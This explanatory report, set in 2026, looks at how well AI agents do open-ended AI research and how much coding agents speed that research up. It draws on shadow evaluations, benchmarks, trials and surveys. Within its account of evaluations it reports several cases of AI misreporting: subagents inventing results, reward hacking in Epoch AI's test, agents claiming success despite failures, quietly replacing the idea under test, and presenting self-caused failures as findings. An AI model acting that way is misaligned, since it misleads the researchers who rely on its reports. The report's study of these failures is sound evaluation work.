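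Claude Opus 4.8 did the work in a harness called OpenClaw. For each paper it had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, separate credits for GPUs, and full internet access. It could send drafts to a subagent that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. People intervened to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and request a more readable rewrite.

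| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired GPU servers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. In a survey before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about errors had expected the agents to get stuck in ones they couldn't resolve. In the same survey, the median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that the papers would earn at least a "weak accept".

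The agents also produced a few minor findings that interested the graders. One concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful answers in one narrow area starts to misbehave more widely. The Personas agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not cause this.

### Where the projects went wrong

The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the human researchers' own early ideas, but the agents discarded them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and did not change its approach after that, although it had about 110 hours left.

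The agent wrote a paper arguing that nothing inside the model could provide the alarm. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The paper also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions. It beat two existing methods on artificial data, but on real data its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (guessing scores 0.5). Both agents tried their most ambitious ideas first and dropped them after weak tests, which left them with the least interesting ones.

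The subagent that reviewed the drafts never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the faults that the human graders later listed, including the hand-picked traits in the Personas paper. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the paper was accurate but had little to report. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, noted that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

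The AI reviews were also too mild. They mostly gave "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, and they listed fatal flaws among many small ones. Both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool. It's unclear whether the AI reviewers could recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts.

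Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Like the agents that stopped early in *RECLAIM*, they could have used the remaining resources to test their ideas properly. They also lost track of their instructions over the six days. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review, and only one agent used its paid credit for the best reviewing tool.

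Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, whereas Epoch AI did. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught every case. The two tests used different models and prompts, which may explain the contrast. Another possible explanation is that Epoch AI's agents could raise their score through lucky reruns, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents were writing for reviewers who had already criticised them for weak evidence.

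### Whether a better harness would help

Two-thirds of survey respondents thought that limitations of the harness might explain a failure. OpenClaw had a bug that crashed sessions, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context at each restart. Sessions crashed 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. But the Personas run had the same failures despite fewer crashes, and it was also a clear rejection.

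As a further check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. A loop restarted the agent whenever it stopped early and gave it a fresh review of its draft. The agent found a dataset with real changes in it, a clear improvement, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution. It also mismanaged the budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, so little remained to properly test the one it chose.

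More reasoning did help. In pilot runs where Opus 4.8 did no extended reasoning, it skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that Kirgis and colleagues didn't send them to the graders. Changes to the harness were less successful. The researchers asked Claude Fable 5 to study the pilot logs and redesign the harness. It made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none of them seemed to address the main problems.

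Kirgis and colleagues explain that they could not use Fable 5 for the research itself because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may also have lowered its InnovationEval result, although it led Prime Intellect's optimizer trials in August.

In 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, an outside expert says that the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter harness would solve some of the problems. This is plausible for the page limits and the unused budget, since a program can enforce both. It is less clear how a harness could detect when an experiment is too small to justify dropping an idea. One rerun with a different model makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone was to blame, but someone may still build a much better harness.

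### Graders with a stake in the question

The graders may have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the papers, or because they had answered the same questions in their own way. A preference for their own approach can't fully explain their criticism, since they liked the agents' early hypotheses, which were close to theirs, and objected to what followed. The AI reviewers had no approach of their own to defend, and most of them rejected the drafts too. Some faults can also be counted. The Personas paper had no figures in its main text and 16 references, compared with 15 figures and 52 references in the human paper.

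The study's designers also had expectations. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for thinking recursive self-improvement is unlikely to lead soon to runaway superintelligence. They recruited collaborators with other views and released the reviews, along with the logs for the paper that is now public. The core team sees a lack of creativity and judgement in the logs, while some of these collaborators see faulty reasoning, or an agent that is stuck on a belief and can't take in new evidence.

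The larger problem is that the study had only two main runs, one rerun and two pilots, all on two papers intended for a leading conference. Agents might do better on modest questions that need less originality. The human researchers also had months, but the agents did not use up their budgets, which suggests that more time alone would not have saved their papers.

### A hundred and forty smaller inventions

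A benchmark can cover many more questions if it fixes most of each project in advance. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning, including language models, robotics and weather forecasting. Each task asks the agent to improve one component, such as an optimizer or a loss function. The rest is fixed, including the test program and general settings such as the number of passes through the data. Where the agent can change the model, a size cap prevents it from winning by making the model bigger.

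Agents receive at least three strong human-designed methods with their full code. Before including a task, Lyu and colleagues checked that each method could fit within the part of the program the agent may edit and that it reproduced its published performance there. This check guards against a set-up too restrictive for any good method to succeed. Supplying the methods also makes memorised answers less useful, since repeating a known method will rarely beat the best one supplied. The agents had no web search in the main experiments.

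The weakest human method scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. For a measure with a natural maximum, such as accuracy, the formula is

score = [(x − worst) / (maximum − worst)]^γ,

where x is the agent's result and γ is the value that gives the best human method exactly 0.5. Suppose the human methods range from 70 to 90 per cent accuracy. Then γ is about 1.71, and an agent that reaches 92 per cent scores 0.59.

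The agent's method must work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and the task score is the geometric mean of the results. A method that scores 0.6 in two settings and 0.1 in the third gets 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.43. This scoring penalises tricks that work in only one setting. The speedruns cannot detect such tricks because they have a single target.

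Lyu and colleagues ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on all 140 tasks. They ran ten more, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on a subset of 30. The agents did not come close to reliably matching the best human methods, even though they had the code for those methods. They were better at tuning than at producing a new method that worked in every setting. Human experts who read the submissions found few new mechanisms, and those they found often had little justification.

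Giving the agents extra attempts, computation or background material did not remove the problem. Lyu and colleagues found that agents could search, tune and recombine familiar parts, but had trouble planning experiments and using a limited number of trials to support a general claim. This agrees with the shadow evaluations, although in this study people had already chosen the question, the data and the measure of success. The study covered 140 tasks, so the pattern can't be explained by a poor choice of two papers.

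### Newer models and expiring tests

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast and that the models they tested score far better than models from a year earlier would have. METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

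Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes the newest broad test, a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges that Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026. Agents get 12 hours and access to H100 chips, and they have to develop their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested still fell below the target.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation with Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers, and Epoch AI intends to extend InnovationEval. Both evaluations will need a steady supply of research that the models weren't trained on. Hübotter and colleagues published SDPO in January 2026, and by September a leading model could rebuild part of it from memory.

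## Why invention lags behind programming

The core of Muon is about a dozen lines long, and coding agents write far longer programs every day. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Part of the gap comes from the resources needed to test whether an idea works. The rest seems to come from what models learn in training and how they interpret their own results.

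### What it costs to test an idea

An agent that fixes a bug can usually run the program's tests in seconds and get a clear result. Testing a new training method takes longer because the agent has to train a model first, and the result is noisy. Each agent in InnovationEval has 3,000 GPU-hours, which is enough for 36,000 of the five-minute runs in Karpathy's autoresearch but only about 125 runs of the size used in the SDPO paper.

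Noise makes small gains especially expensive to detect. Suppose single runs vary with a standard deviation of σ and the new method is better by d. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each of the two methods needs about

n = 12.4 × (σ/d)²

runs. In the SDPO experiments, σ was about 1.2 percentage points and the full gain over GRPO was 7.6, so one run of each method would do. A rough first version that gained one point would need 18 runs of each, or 36 in total, which is more than a quarter of the agent's budget. An agent can therefore have the right idea, test it once and see nothing.

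The compute required matters even more when developers train the agents, because reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts. If a coding test takes a minute, scoring 100,000 attempts takes under 1,700 hours of processor time. Running 100,000 projects with InnovationEval's compute budget would take 300 million GPU-hours, or more than 34,000 chips running for a year. Developers can train agents on much shorter projects, but those give the agents little practice in deciding how to use a week.

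Expensive experiments can't be the whole explanation, because agents often leave much of their budget unspent, as both did in the shadow evaluations. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tested agents in ResearchArena, also concludes that compute is not the bottleneck. The lack of a measurable goal isn't the bottleneck either, since InnovationEval had a numerical score and the best agent in Owen and Bye's report still achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's gain.

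### A preference for familiar solutions

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI turn a machine-learning idea into a paper. Six agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, hypotheses, plans and evaluation. Claude Code, running Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, did the programming and most of the writing. Three attempts failed during the experiments or when the results came in. The fourth produced a paper on why one method fails to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

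The models kept returning to whatever was common in their training data, even when their instructions ruled it out. In one project, the agent had to search for the latest version of its software libraries, but it skipped the search and installed an old version of a program for the card game Hanabi. When something went wrong, the agent often blamed the newer libraries and switched back to the ones from its training data.

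Mistakes like these are easy to fix. A more serious problem is that models learn from published work, which contains many solutions but few of the failed attempts that led to them. Trehan and Chopra cite the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who used GPT-5 Pro on problems posed by Paul Erdős and found it too confident in existing methods. Sawhney and Sellke were not surprised, because mathematicians rarely write down why an obvious strategy fails. Trehan and Chopra add that nobody records which papers an expert decided to ignore.

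Familiar solutions are often good ones. In the speedrun records, imported and adapted ideas produced most of the speed-up. Developers can also supply the missing records of failed experiments, since agents now generate these logs by the thousand. RSI-Dojo has already used recorded runs to train better agents.

### Misreading the results

One of Trehan and Chopra's failed projects was meant to combine a search through possible actions with a world model, a network that predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action. Training ran into time limits after 1 per cent of its steps. The agent treated the slow progress as a fault and rewrote the program to use a simpler, standard method, which removed the idea the project was supposed to test. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift, and it contributed to all three failures.

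The agents also accepted poor results too readily. In one case they tested a hypothesis even though the baseline was performing 95 per cent below its published level, which made the comparison meaningless. They reported success despite obvious failures, and in their write-ups they called their work the first of its kind whatever the results. Trehan and Chopra suspect that post-training is responsible, because it rewards models for being agreeable and helpful. Training on coding tasks may add to the problem, since a simple program that runs can pass tests that an ambitious unfinished one would fail.

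Four ideas, each with one reported implementation, are too few to show how common these mistakes are. Trehan and Chopra also stopped most failed experiments themselves, so the agents had few chances to recover. The models date from 2025, but newer ones make some of the same mistakes.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye graded AI on the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, using the standards they apply to people. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that need judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could carry out. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key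 finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch AI tested six models in November, and none met its standard for employees. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important results. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This last weakness is serious for invention, because an agent that can't recognise the better of two results gains little from producing more.

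### Learning what is worth trying

Anthropic has measured one form of research judgement directly. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better.

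Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. The improvement is about twice its standard error with 129 moments, so it's probably real.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64 per cent doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If both rates applied to Mythos Preview, over two-thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be poor for it to win more than half of all comparisons. This calculation is a little unfair to the model, since it can't win by suggesting the same good step as the researcher. The test also covers decisions within an investigation that someone else had started, and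 tracking down the cause of a crash is closer to debugging than to choosing a research question.

Training can improve this kind of judgement, but the obvious method, rewarding the average score, may discourage bold ideas. For example, a safe idea might always raise the score by 1, while a bold one raises it by 20 in one case out of 20 and otherwise lowers it by 1. The bold idea gains only 0.05 on average, so a model that learns to maximise its average score will choose the safe one every time. But a researcher who tries 50 such bold ideas has a 92 per cent chance of at least one big success and can discard the rest. Si and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tried to train a model to have better research ideas: its ideas became safer and its best result did not improve. Rewarding the best result in a group of attempts might help, though the training signal would be noisier because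 it would depend on rare successes.

### An algorithm for 3-SAT

In October 2026 an AI system did invent an important algorithm by itself. The algorithm solves 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition involves up to three variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the number of steps any algorithm needs must grow exponentially with n. More precisely, it held that for some constant c greater than zero, no algorithm solves every case in 2^(cn) steps.

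Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis. The exponent in its algorithm's running time grows more slowly than n, so for any positive c, the algorithm needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. It also counts all the solutions, which is a harder problem. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The proof also exists in Lean 4, which lets a computer check every step. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis at about the same time, also with a machine-checked proof. AI has proved several other famous open conjectures in 2026.

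This is strong evidence that language models can do more than recombine familiar solutions. No existing paper contained the answer, and much of the literature assumed the opposite. For example, one work Anthropic cites shows that a standard way of comparing two texts can't become much faster unless a stronger version of the hypothesis is false.

The success may not carry over to learning algorithms, because proofs and experiments give very different feedback. A proof checker returns the same result every time, whereas the result of a training run depends partly on luck. A proof also covers every value of n, while an experiment covers only the models and data that someone has tried. Lion improved image models considerably and language models much less, and nobody could have proved this in advance. An agent doing mathematics can also build on each step it has proved, but a change to training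 code that helps at first may become useless after the next change, as Prime Intellect's agents found.

With a proof, people can even trust a result without understanding it. Anthropic posted its paper under the label "Human understanding: some parts". For a learning algorithm, there is no theorem to check that would show whether a model trained with it will write better programs. The 3-SAT proof has a similar limit, since it describes only what happens as n grows. Timed tests would still be needed to find out whether the algorithm beats existing software on problems of ordinary size.

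There are also reasons to expect some of the ability to carry over. Solving a hard open problem involves trying approaches, noticing that they fail and starting again, which agents did badly in the shadow evaluations. Some questions about learning algorithms are also mathematical. For example, one proof has shown that SDPO's kind of self-distillation can settle on a suboptimal way of answering. A model that is good at proofs could rule out some bad methods before anyone pays for a training run. But better mathematics doesn't always make a better training method. When Kimi K3 made Muon's rescaling almost perfectly even, the model it trained got slightly worse.

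Automated searches found Lion and DiscoRL by experiment alone, so inventing a learning algorithm does not require a proof. Those searches ran enormous numbers of tests and used scoring systems that people had designed. The 3-SAT result suggests that current models can supply much of the creativity such a search needs, at least in mathematics, but it doesn't show that they can succeed with few tests and unreliable scores.

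### Expectations in 2021 and 2024

In *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen, who later co-wrote the InnovationEval report, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about which parts of their work AI could take over. All eight expected automation in the next five years to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. That prediction has held up well. They also pointed out that high-level planning takes relatively little of a researcher's time but is crucial to a project's success.

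| Task | View in 2024 | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for an experiment | Easier to automate | Agents write and run hundreds of experiments |
| Debugging | Easier to automate | Agents fix most of their own errors and repair crashed servers |
| Making a system more efficient | Unclear | Agents have beaten some human speed records |
| Planning experiments in detail | Unclear | Agents often rely on tests that are too small |
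| Research directions and new ideas | Harder to automate | Reasonable first ideas, few new methods |
| Interpreting results | Harder to automate | Agents still mistake flaws in the set-up for findings |

The researchers disagreed more about the pace. The two most optimistic predicted that within five years agents would carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions. Agents could do this for many experiments after about two years. Two others expected coding assistants to improve but have only a modest effect on AI research.

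Branwen's 2021 prediction has a more mixed record. Its pessimism about everyday programming may have been justified for that year's Codex, but not for long. On SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real bugs in existing software, scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years, according to Anthropic. Agents can now run the tests and correct many of their own mistakes, whereas Branwen had assumed that a person would need to check all the code.

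Branwen was right that models would be good at writing short learning programs and proposing plausible changes to them. Claude Opus 4.7 built a strong Connect Four player in three hours, and most of the Claude models' ideas in the Stanford search ran successfully. Branwen also assumed that tests would take little compute and that gains would carry over to large models. This is roughly true of much of the speedrun but not of SDPO, which needed long runs and did worse than the baseline in a test with a small model.

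A short program can also be very hard to find. The image-recognition network in Branwen's example is specified by 1,032 bits, which can distinguish about 10³¹⁰ possibilities. If the remaining candidates all look equally good, each additional bit doubles the number of tests. A budget of 125 runs therefore covers only about the last seven bits, and the agent has to determine the rest by judgement. A code generator rules out an enormous number of nonsensical programs, but often leaves too many plausible ones that don't help.

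The undated essay *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* describes a small test of this kind, in which its author asks models to reproduce an old paper about evolving 3D shapes. The paper's code is only about 500 lines long. Early models needed detailed instructions, while newer ones need little more than a link to the paper. They still have trouble installing an image-recognition model and judging the shapes by eye. The author considers the concept the most interesting part of the paper, and hasn't yet seen a model come up with a similarly simple and neat idea.

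### A lasting limit or a delay

Anthropic considers two interpretations of the gap. More data and computation might not produce the judgement of a great researcher, in which case progress would have to wait for a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. Or research taste might be something that AI fails at for a time and then learns, as it did with explaining jokes and solving riddles. Anthropic leans towards the second because every capability it can measure has kept improving. On its most open-ended coding problems, Claude's success rate rose from 26 to 76 per cent in the six months to May 2026, as judged by another Claude.

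Results on Epoch AI's work tasks also support the idea of a delay. When the researcher Anson Ho first tried to automate his own job there in February, AI failed every task. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Hong and colleagues therefore dropped that task from the test, and Epoch AI partly automated the work. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 82 per cent on that round's tasks.

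Kapoor and Narayanan are more doubtful. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they expect fast progress wherever success is easy to verify, such as in making existing systems more efficient, but they don't think this will by itself lead to broad recursive self-improvement. They leave open how quickly more targeted training and better harnesses could overcome agents' lack of creativity and judgement. There is some evidence that models can be similar in one kind of ability and differ in the other. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but Hong found a gap of 17 percentage points between them on real work.

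The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because AI could keep improving at invention while falling further behind its progress in programming. Most of the known causes of the gap look like problems of cost and practice. Developers can address them by recording failed experiments, training agents on longer projects and rewarding careful testing, but all of this is slower and more expensive than scoring computer programs. There is little evidence of a permanent barrier, and the 3-SAT result makes one seem less likely. But no coding agent has yet invented a training method that other developers have adopted as widely as Muon.

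## How much automated coding speeds up AI research

An AI system can speed up research without inventing anything. If agents do the programming, people have more time for ideas and can test more of them. The speedup depends on how much of the project was programming.

### The limit set by everything else

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and programming accounts for a share p of it. Agents make the programming s times as fast, so it now takes p/s. Everything else still takes 1 − p. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

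S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

This is the exact form of Amdahl's law, which Branwen cited in 2021. If half the work is programming and agents do it ten times as fast, S = 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 2 in this case, so even instant code could not make the project more than twice as fast. Raising p helps more. If agents did 90 per cent of the work ten times as fast, S would be 5.3.

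The share p refers to the time people used to spend, so it can't be inferred from the share of code that an AI system writes. Review time also limits s. If reviewing a program takes a person a fifth as long as writing it, s can't exceed 5, however fast the agent is.

The formula is a good guide only if people keep doing the same work in the same order. But a researcher can start a second project while an agent works on the first, and people ask for more code when it becomes easier to produce.

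### What eight times as much code is worth

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared software, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The newer figure is probably a slight underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace every line to its author and ordinary software generates some of the rest. But it measures only who wrote the code. People still decided what to build, and they directed and reviewed the work.

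In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code does jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, which Anthropic would not have paid for. The delay has also moved from writing code to reviewing it, since people now struggle to review all the extra code.

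Kwa (2026), at METR, tried to estimate how much more research an eightfold increase in code implies. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions and had spent half their time on each, their code output could at most have doubled, for the same reason that S can't exceed 2. An eightfold rise therefore suggests the mix of work has changed.

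Kwa's simplest model lets the mix change. It puts research output at

Y = C^β × O^(1 − β),

where C is the amount of code, O is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Each extra piece of code adds something, but less than the one before. With β = 0.5, eight times the code and no change in other work, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

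How much automated coding speeds up AI research may depend on how easily code can replace other work, such as thinking or discussing results. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is low, more code is of little use without more of the other work, and when σ is high, one can largely replace the other. Kwa calculated what each case would imply if code output rose eightfold.

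| Elasticity σ | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

An eightfold rise in code output implies about the same research output whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other work, so agents must have made coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, researchers code nearly all day, so a smaller gain per hour is enough. The similar results are partly a coincidence, because when the elasticity of substitution σ is near 1, its exact value makes almost no difference if code output rises by a factor of e² (about 7.4), which is close to 8.

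The larger uncertainty is whether a line of code is as useful as it used to be. AI probably speeds up work on unimportant code more than work on code where mistakes have serious consequences. Adjusting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer programs for the same purpose. In an early-2025 METR trial, ten developers added about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (margin of error 1.2 to 2.6). If the same holds at Anthropic, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the estimate drops to about 2.

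Kwa also considers barely useful code, such as a tool for drawing a diagram of every task in a project, which people may make because working with agents is fun. Kwa's central estimate, which accounts for these doubts, is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

### Agent workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's research staff use agents. In mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than the staff worked. The median user was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000.

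The first figure measures how long agents run, though *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), published in *Fortune*, described it as more than three days of research output for each human day. An agent that pursues a bad idea for eight hours counts as much as one that solves a problem in that time, and four agents trying the same task count four times.

The number of experiments per researcher is a more relevant measure, and in August it was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its researchers' computing power also grew a great deal over this period. With more computing power, researchers would have run more experiments even without agents, and the published figures don't separate the two causes.

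OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. Quick corrections and lengthy help both count as interventions, so the figure doesn't measure how much human time the agents saved.

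Agents helped most clearly with troubleshooting. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours because few people came. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what agents wrote. That share would be small anyway because plans are shorter than programs, but OpenAI also says people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

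### What trials and surveys found

Unlike usage figures, a randomised trial can show how long the same work would have taken without AI, at least for the tasks it covers. METR (2026) describes two such trials. In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, which were then randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Kwa notes that the developers nevertheless believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

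The slowdown result is now out of date, since it involved the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones, which are speed-ups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times. Both confidence intervals include no effect, running from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase for the returning developers and from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase for the new ones.

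METR thinks the true gains were larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI tended to drop out. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline. Some developers worked on something else while their agents ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

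Surveys avoid the problem of dropouts but depend on people's guesses. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

Between February and April, METR (2026) put more detailed questions to 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. It asked separately about speed and value. If a researcher uses an agent to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten, the agent speeds up that task tenfold. But if the researcher would never have spent ten hours on the chart, the agent adds much less than nine hours of value. The median reported gain was threefold for speed and between 1.4-fold and twofold for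 value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They may have been more careful because they knew about the first trial, or they may have overreacted to it. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. About 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

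METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated from transcripts that the tasks seven technical staff did with Claude Code in January would have taken them 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. This is best read as a loose upper limit on their productivity gain, because it leaves out the work they did without the agent and counts tasks they might otherwise have skipped.

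The trials and surveys therefore conflict less than they appear to, because the trials cover older tools and are likely to miss the biggest gains, while the surveys probably overstate gains. A gain of 1.5 to 2.5 times for a heavy user in mid-2026 would fit most of this evidence, though none of it directly measures the value of research.

### Waiting for chips

Even if every researcher worked four times as fast, AI progress would be less than four times as fast, because experiments also need computation. In METR's speedrun trials, most agents spent the bulk of their money on experiments. If experiments make up 80 per cent of the cost and the agents' own work were free, the same budget would go only 1.25 times as far (1/0.8).

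Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an analysis from April 2026 by an AI safety organisation, offers a rough rule for a whole company:

research speed = L^0.55 × K^0.45,

where L is how many times faster the staff work and K is how much the computation for experiments has grown. The exponents add up to 1, so staff who are four times as fast and have four times the computation would do four times as much research. With the same chips, they would do 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times as much. Redwood Research also assumes that better algorithms and methods produce only two-thirds of AI progress. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not bring about. Overall progress would then speed up by

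(2/3) × 2.1 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75.

Staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research doubted that Anthropic's staff were working even four times as fast, and guessed that the figure was about 1.55. By the same rule, that would speed up progress by less than 20 per cent, while Kwa's figure of 2.5 would speed it up by about 40 per cent.

The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 plausible for the exponent on labour. With those values, a fourfold gain would speed up progress by 1.3 to 2.1 times. Still, the rule shows how Anthropic could write in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's pace of progress while its employees reported a fourfold gain, since the two statements are about different quantities.

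Anthropic's own conversion from productivity to research speed is much more conservative. The company estimated that doubling the pace of research would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood Research is very sceptical, arguing that a company whose staff worked 40 times as fast would surely progress more than twice as fast. If Redwood is right, Anthropic could pass its own warning threshold for automated research much sooner than it expects.

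OpenAI's experience in August suggests that chips are scarce. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and over the following week the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Other models received 17 per cent more, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop, so researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run.

The supply of computation is growing, though, by about threefold a year on Kwa's estimate. By Redwood Research's rule, that growth would raise research speed by a factor of about 1.6 each year even if people worked no faster. Agents can also help teams get more out of their existing chips. If an agent rewrites a training program so that it runs twice as fast, the team can do twice as many of those experiments. This gain doesn't appear in measures of coding speed, but it eases the shortage of computation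 that would otherwise hold the team back.

### When AI research might be automated

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Kahn describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

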